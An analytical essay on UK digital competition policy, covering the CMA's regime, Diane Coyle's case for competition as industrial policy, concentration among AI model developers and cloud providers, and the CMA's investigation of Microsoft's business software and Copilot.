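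American pressure is another possible influence. In August 2025, President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory against American technology companies. The UK had reason to avoid a trade dispute, and every firm the CMA has designated is American. The CMA still designated them two months later. Trade pressure may have affected the choice or timing of later measures, but there is no public evidence that it decided any of them.

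Andy Burnham's government inherited the steer, and Hayter still treated it as current policy in September 2026. He also quoted a government statement backing the CMA to use its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary". This wording is more supportive than a request for proportionate enforcement, but it leaves the decisions with the CMA and doesn't replace the steer.

### Coyle's case for competition as industrial policy

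Industrial policy means government action to change what an economy can produce. Economists have often seen it as the opposite of competition policy, because subsidising one company puts its rivals at a disadvantage. Coyle (2025), in *The Relationship Between Competition Policy and Industrial Policy*, argued that the two should work together in some markets. She criticised the government while serving on its Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, and she defended a regime that she had helped to design.

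Her argument begins with the government's own goal of building a British digital and AI industry. The UK has strong research, active venture capital investors and many small technology companies. But large American companies dominate most digital markets, and their scale makes it almost impossible for a newcomer to grow. Early investors therefore sell to one of those companies, and the start-up never becomes a large British business. Coyle concluded that the industrial strategy cannot succeed in this sector without strong use of the new competition powers.

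She reasoned differently about advanced manufacturing, where a country may already have a successful exporter. There, she thought policy might focus on making sure that company keeps innovating.

Coyle sorted the tools of industrial policy into three groups to show where it fits together with competition policy. The first group, which is broadly aligned with competition, includes interoperability standards, training, and government contracts that new companies can bid for. Her example of a standard is GSM, a common European system for mobile phones. Because many manufacturers could make compatible equipment, they could produce on a large scale and still compete.

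A second group can affect competition somewhat, depending on the details. Public research funding, for instance, can help a whole industry, but it favours particular companies if only they can use the results. Loans, tax breaks and export guarantees are also in this group.

The third group may conflict with competition. It includes subsidies for individual companies, regulations that are costly for newcomers, and data sharing between competitors. Regulation and government purchasing each appear in both the first and third groups, because their effect depends on their design. For example, a government department that requires bidders to show ten years of accounts excludes every start-up, whereas a smaller contract without that condition could give a start-up its first major customer.

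This classification is useful for spotting conflicts but not for resolving them. A subsidy might weaken competition at home and still create a company that can compete abroad. A minister would need to know the size of both effects, which the table doesn't include.

Project Kangaroo, a joint video-on-demand service planned by BBC Worldwide, ITV and Channel 4, shows how difficult such a choice can be. The Competition Commission blocked it in 2009, the year Coyle left the Commission, because it feared that the broadcasters' combined programmes would shut out new competitors. Coyle has since criticised the decision, arguing that online video was always likely to tip and that the ban made it easier for an American company, Netflix, to become the leader. She was a BBC trustee at the time, so she was not a detached observer, and it is far from certain that Kangaroo could have matched Netflix's spending.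 Coyle thinks regulating Google could help a British industry, but her view that blocking Kangaroo may have hurt one shows that she is not simply calling for tougher enforcement everywhere.

### How strong is the evidence on growth?

Coyle offers little direct evidence of how many British start-ups the dominant platforms hold back. Her statement that a sale to a large American technology company is the "only exit" for early investors is too strong, because Wise, a London money-transfer company, listed on the stock market in 2021. But Wise's history fits her broader argument, since the company benefited from gaining direct access in 2018 to the UK's Faster Payments system, which had previously been reserved for banks and building societies.

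The think tank IPPR's *Big tech market power holds us back* (2026) reports that 79% of the 417 businesses surveyed for it by the polling company Opinium were concerned about large technology companies using their dominance to limit competition. Respondents ranked these companies' market power as the second-biggest constraint on their growth, ahead of finance and talent. More than a third had decided in the previous two years not to offer a product because a major technology company dominated the market.

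That last figure is the most useful because it covers what businesses say they actually did. But the survey included only businesses that rely significantly on large platforms or digital infrastructure, so the results do not represent British business as a whole. They also do not show whether the abandoned products would have succeeded. IPPR also asked about three proposed competition measures and found that, on average, 72% of businesses thought each one would help them cut prices or improve their products. These businesses would like better terms from their suppliers, and their prediction is weak evidence of how much they would pass on to customers.

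In *Bottleneck Britain*, the report based on this survey, IPPR blames a lack of support from senior politicians and finds no fault with the Act itself. It recommends a new steer that would prioritise lowering barriers to entry over investment by the dominant companies.

Google told Decision Marketing that Android generated over £9.9 billion in revenue for British developers and supported more than 450,000 UK jobs. These figures show how much business depends on Android, which could equally be a reason to regulate. They don't show how much of that business would disappear if Google had to offer developers better terms.

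Even if the rules increase competition, British companies may not be the main winners, though British users would still gain from better or cheaper services. The revised choice screens could help ChatGPT and Perplexity, which are both American. Contactless access is more promising for Coyle's argument, because the UK has many financial technology companies that could offer an alternative to Apple Pay.

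### Who should make the political choices?

Competition authorities have usually presented their work as technical, and independence protects them from lobbying. Coyle thinks technical analysis by an independent authority is no longer enough when a decision may determine which company or technology leads a market for decades, because choosing between possible futures for the economy involves values as well as calculation.

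It isn't clear who should make that choice. The CMA has the expertise to analyse markets but no electoral mandate to set the country's economic direction. Ministers have that mandate, but companies may capture them, and governments have a long record of backing businesses that fail. Tirole has warned that giving one agency several missions can make it less accountable. The barrister George Peretz has suggested that ministers set limits on how the CMA uses its digital powers or, failing that, that a separate, independent CMA panel consider disputed cases.

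The 2025 steer is close to what Peretz recommended and, in form, to what Coyle has called for, which is a political strategy that guides expert decisions. She thinks the government chose the wrong direction for digital markets, but a system that lets elected ministers set priorities will sometimes produce ones she considers mistaken. Replacing the chair is more troubling than publishing a steer, because the public can criticise a steer, whereas a chair who fears dismissal may become cautious without anyone being able to tell.

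Coyle proposes closer coordination between the CMA and the officials who design industrial policy, drawing on the CMA's knowledge of individual markets. This would make conflicts between them visible, but she doesn't specify who would have the final say if, for example, the CMA concluded that a rule for Google would help British start-ups and ministers feared that it would cost the country a new data centre.

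## Concentration among AI developers

Data centres also matter in Coyle's writing on AI, because developing the most capable models takes enormous computing power. The Furman panel said little about computing power in 2019. It asked the government and the CMA to keep monitoring whether machine learning led to anti-competitive conduct or harmed consumers. It thought the existing large companies might gain most from AI because they held the most data. In three articles in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Coyle emphasised computing power instead.

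### The 2023 warning

In *Preempting a Generative AI Monopoly*, Coyle (2023) argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need such costly computing power that few companies may be able to enter the market. If regulators did nothing, she warned, one or two companies could come to dominate it, "like every digital market before it".

The comparison with earlier digital markets is only partly right. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a chatbot's answers are not much better for one person because a neighbour uses it too. Each answer also uses chips and electricity, so serving another user costs more than it does for a search engine. The main advantage of size is that a developer can spread the cost of training over more subscribers. Suppose a developer spends £2 billion on a model that lasts a year, charges £10 a month and spends £6 a month serving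 each subscriber. It has £48 a year left from each subscriber after serving costs, so it needs about 42 million subscribers to recover the training cost. If the next model costs £10 billion, it needs about 208 million. Such a market could end up with very few developers even without network effects.

Coyle added a second concern in *Unlocking AI's Potential for Everyone*, published by Diplomatic Courier in September 2023. The largest technology companies were already bundling language models with services that people used, which could extend their dominance into AI. Suppose a business values a specialist's AI assistant at £25 per worker a month and its office software supplier's assistant at £15. If they cost £20 and £12, the business buys the specialist's, because it gains £5 rather than £3. If the supplier then includes its own assistant at no extra charge, the business gains £15 from using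 it, and the specialist would have to cut its price below £10 to win. The business benefits this year, but fewer people will invest in building a better assistant. Coyle described this conflict between static and dynamic effects in 2018.

She also worried about the companies that use AI. In *The promise and peril of generative AI*, published in Social Europe, she drew on the economist James Bessen's argument that complex software favours the largest firms, which have the money and skills to adopt it. If only a handful of companies could build services on the new models, they might shut out everyone else, and the wider economy would gain little.

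Coyle considered that open-source models might keep the market competitive without intervention. She compared them to Firefox, which she said had taken users from Google's Chrome browser, and to Android, which had taken users from Apple. But Chrome arrived four years after Firefox and overtook it, and Google funded Android. These examples suggest that open software does best when a large company distributes it. By September she was more doubtful, and cited a comparison in which the large companies' paid services performed much better than open models on most criteria. She returned to the subject in a 2024 chapter on open-source AI with Hayane Dahmen.

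### A public alternative and common connections

Coyle's February article proposed two kinds of public body. One was a "CERN for generative AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory that many governments fund together. It would develop ways to prevent fakery, trolling and other online harms, so it would not necessarily offer its own chatbot. The other was a publicly funded competitor with a different business model, much like the public social network she had proposed in "The Public Option".

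Cost is the obvious difficulty with a public competitor. CERN spends between $1 billion and $2 billion a year. In 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet, Google's parent company, up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). Together, that is about $2 billion a day. Some of it pays for things other than AI, but no government has proposed a public developer on anything like this scale.

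A public body could do useful work without matching the leading AI developers. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. It was well behind the best commercial models, but it showed that public researchers could build a language model and publish how they did it. Governments can also provide computing power and leave others to build the models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, found in 2025 that people were increasingly calling for public alternatives at every level of AI infrastructure. Coyle's interest in public provision continued with a 2025 report on shared digital infrastructure.

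She also co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with 18 others, led by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and Haydn Belfield. They argued that governments can regulate AI through chips more easily than through data or algorithms, because chips are physical, countable and made by very few companies. By regulating chips, governments could track the largest training projects, share out computing power or stop dangerous uses. They also warned that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. The argument is in tension with Coyle's work on competition, since a market with many chip suppliers and cloud companies would be healthier but harder to supervise.

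Her other remedy was interoperability. She pointed to telephone companies, whose customers can call each other because the networks follow common standards. In AI, she argued, a Microsoft 365 subscriber should, for example, be able to use Google's PaLM 2 model instead of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. She traced the principle to earlier antitrust cases over Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player.

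Coyle did not think that interoperability could apply inside the models, because even their creators don't understand how they work. Her conclusion is right, but it depends less on this lack of understanding than she implied. A model consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and a number in one model has no counterpart in another. Engineers couldn't take the part of PaLM 2 that summarises text and fit it into GPT-4, even if they understood both models perfectly. Customers don't need matching parts to change supplier, since they can replace the whole model, provided the new one can reach the same documents and tools.

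In *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), other researchers at the Bennett School proposed using public contracts to give British AI suppliers a reliable first customer. The paper also argued that competition policy could stop concentration from locking in dependence on foreign companies, but that the UK treats competition and foreign dependence separately. According to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2026), a House of Commons report later cited Aleksei Turobov's suggestion of reserving a growing share of public AI spending, outside defence, for UK-owned and UK-based firms. This could help British companies that build applications, but much of the dependence would remain if those applications ran on an American model in an American company's data centre.

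### The market in late 2026

The strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so two of the three leaders are much younger than the platforms the Furman panel studied. The lead also changes hands quickly. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it.

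This counts against part of Coyle's 2023 argument. She wrote that the large technology companies were the ones with the resources to develop the most powerful models, but only Google among them is now a leader. There are also three close competitors, more than the one or two she feared, although three years may be too short a time to test her argument.

But large technology companies helped finance the newcomers. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which Coyle mentioned in her first article, followed an earlier $1 billion. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google also owned a stake. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy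 $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

These deals don't make OpenAI and Anthropic subsidiaries. Both buy computing power from several companies and can move some work if one supplier raises its prices. Still, the large cloud companies earn money when a newcomer succeeds, even if their own models do badly. Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. Coyle was too pessimistic about who could build the best models, but her concern about who owns the computing power has held up better. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. Their plans for 2026 add up to about $740 billion. The gap with everyone else was already wide in 2024. The US government agency NTIA noted in *Competition, Innovation, Research*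 that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, when leading universities had only hundreds.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the best argument against her pessimism. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. He used benchmark scores, which may miss differences in reliability on real work. Even so, a developer that charges too much for an older model now risks losing customers to a free one that is nearly as good.

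The effect on concentration is less clear. In the earlier example, the developer earned £4 a month from each subscriber. Suppose an open-weight model catches up after three months and forces the price down until the developer earns only £1. Over the year it earns £21 per subscriber instead of £48, so it needs 95 million subscribers rather than 42 million to recover its £2 billion. Customers pay less, but fewer developers can afford to train a leading model, so the frontier can become more concentrated. People also need chips to run open-weight models, and many rent those chips from the same cloud companies.

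Microsoft (2026) argues in its evidence to the CMA that competition is strong. It says AI has made it much easier for small teams to build business software, and that many customers use several AI assistants. It also says ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users and that Google's Gemini has grown from nothing to over 900 million monthly users in two years. Because one figure is weekly and the other monthly, they don't show that the services are equally popular. Microsoft also reports that 48% of Okta's customers use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Okta helps companies sign in to software from different suppliers, so its customers are probably more likely than most to mix suppliers.

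A person can easily use several chatbots by asking each one the same question, but personal agents may be harder to switch between. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts that a user connects. On 2 December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune, December 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026).

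After a year, an agent may have a record of a user's preferences and access to dozens of accounts. A user who switched to a competitor would have to rebuild both. A company that owns an email service or a shop could also give its own agent better access than it gives others. Meta's model is not among the three leaders, so Muse's rapid start may owe something to Meta's existing audience, although the figures don't distinguish this from the effect of the product's quality. Data mobility and interoperability suit this problem well because a user could move the agent's stored preferences, though not parts of the model.

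### How far the UK regime reaches AI

No company has strategic market status for developing AI models. To designate OpenAI or Anthropic for that activity, the CMA would have to look at least five years ahead and find entrenched market power. That would be difficult when the leading developer can change within weeks. The regime covers AI mostly through products people already use.

Google's designation in search covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which generate answers to searches, and the rule on publisher controls applies to such features. The designation excludes the Gemini assistant, although the CMA said it would keep this under review. The CMA's rules may therefore apply when someone asks Google Search a question but not when they ask Gemini the same one. Excluding Gemini made sense when few people used an assistant in place of a search engine, but it will be harder to defend if many do.

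The CMA has also studied the wider market. In September 2023 it published its first report on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In an April 2024 update it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It was concerned that these companies could restrict access to chips and data, steer customers towards their own AI services and use partnerships to strengthen their positions. The reports set out principles but did not bind any company. Coyle had raised much the same concerns about computing power and bundling.

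The CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows the limits of merger law. The CMA asked for comments in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate. Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA did not find that this influence had since grown into control. There was therefore no new merger to examine, and the CMA never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. The Furman panel's balance of harms test would not have helped, because it applies only after the CMA has established that there is a merger.

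The CMA had a more direct route through cloud services. In her first 2023 article, Coyle welcomed Ofcom's investigation of the cloud market, which led to a full CMA inquiry that October. The inquiry ended in July 2025 by recommending that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon should have strategic market status in cloud services, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*. It found that AI's influence on cloud competition had been limited so far but expected it to grow, City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance* reported.

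On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board chose not to open those investigations. Microsoft and Amazon had offered to act on interoperability and on egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. At a hypothetical 5p per gigabyte, an AI developer would pay £50,000 to move a million gigabytes of training data to a cheaper provider. It might pay that once, but not every time it wanted to use two clouds together. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* (2026) noted that the commitments are not binding. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), the law firm Macfarlanes thought the decision would raise questions about whether the CMA was underusing its new powers.

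The CMA promised to review progress after six months. In October it concluded that further action could improve customers' choice, and in November it began collecting evidence from cloud developers about two kinds of technical tool, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). More than three and a half years after Coyle's article, the CMA has not imposed any binding requirements on cloud services under the digital regime.

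### Copilot and Coyle's Microsoft 365 example

The board opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, a case very close to the example Coyle gave in 2023. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) estimates that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on this software at work. The inquiry covers Copilot features in programs such as Word and Outlook, and whether bundling, default settings or limited technical access make it harder for rivals to compete. In October the CMA proposed designating Microsoft. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA also planned to examine whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

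Microsoft says in its evidence that its platform is already open and that customers can add AI tools from Google, Anthropic and others through the same technical connections Microsoft uses. It also supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI agents connect to data and tools. The industry has therefore begun, without a regulator ordering it, to build the kind of interoperability that Coyle wanted.

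A competitor (Anonymous provider of AI services, 2026) disputes that the access is equal, telling the CMA that rivals get poorer access than Copilot to the emails, meetings and documents that make an assistant useful at work. It says customers need a Copilot licence to use one important connection, even with another company's agent. If so, an open standard would do little for competition, because Microsoft would still decide who could use the connection and what it cost.

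They also disagree about bundling, but here both descriptions may be accurate. Microsoft calls Copilot an optional paid addition. Its competitor says that most business licences include a basic version, Copilot Chat, at no extra cost, and that this leads customers towards the paid one. This resembles the bundling example above, except that the free assistant is a simpler product. A customer may still pay for a specialist's assistant if it is much better.

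*Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, said that the proposed category of business software was too broad and that ordinary antitrust law was better suited to any problems. Microsoft similarly argued that the CMA had grouped together products that face different competitors, and that commercial success is not evidence of entrenched power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). A narrower investigation of Copilot would avoid some of these objections, but it might miss the source of Copilot's advantage, which is its access to email, files and identity systems.

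The anonymous competitor wants the CMA to make Microsoft's own AI products use only the connections available to everyone. Microsoft would then have a strong reason to make those connections work well, and the CMA would not have to judge each complaint about access. But the rule could delay new Copilot features until Microsoft had built a secure public version of each connection. Before choosing a remedy, the CMA could test the central disagreement by giving Copilot and a rival assistant the same tasks, files and permissions, and comparing what each can access.
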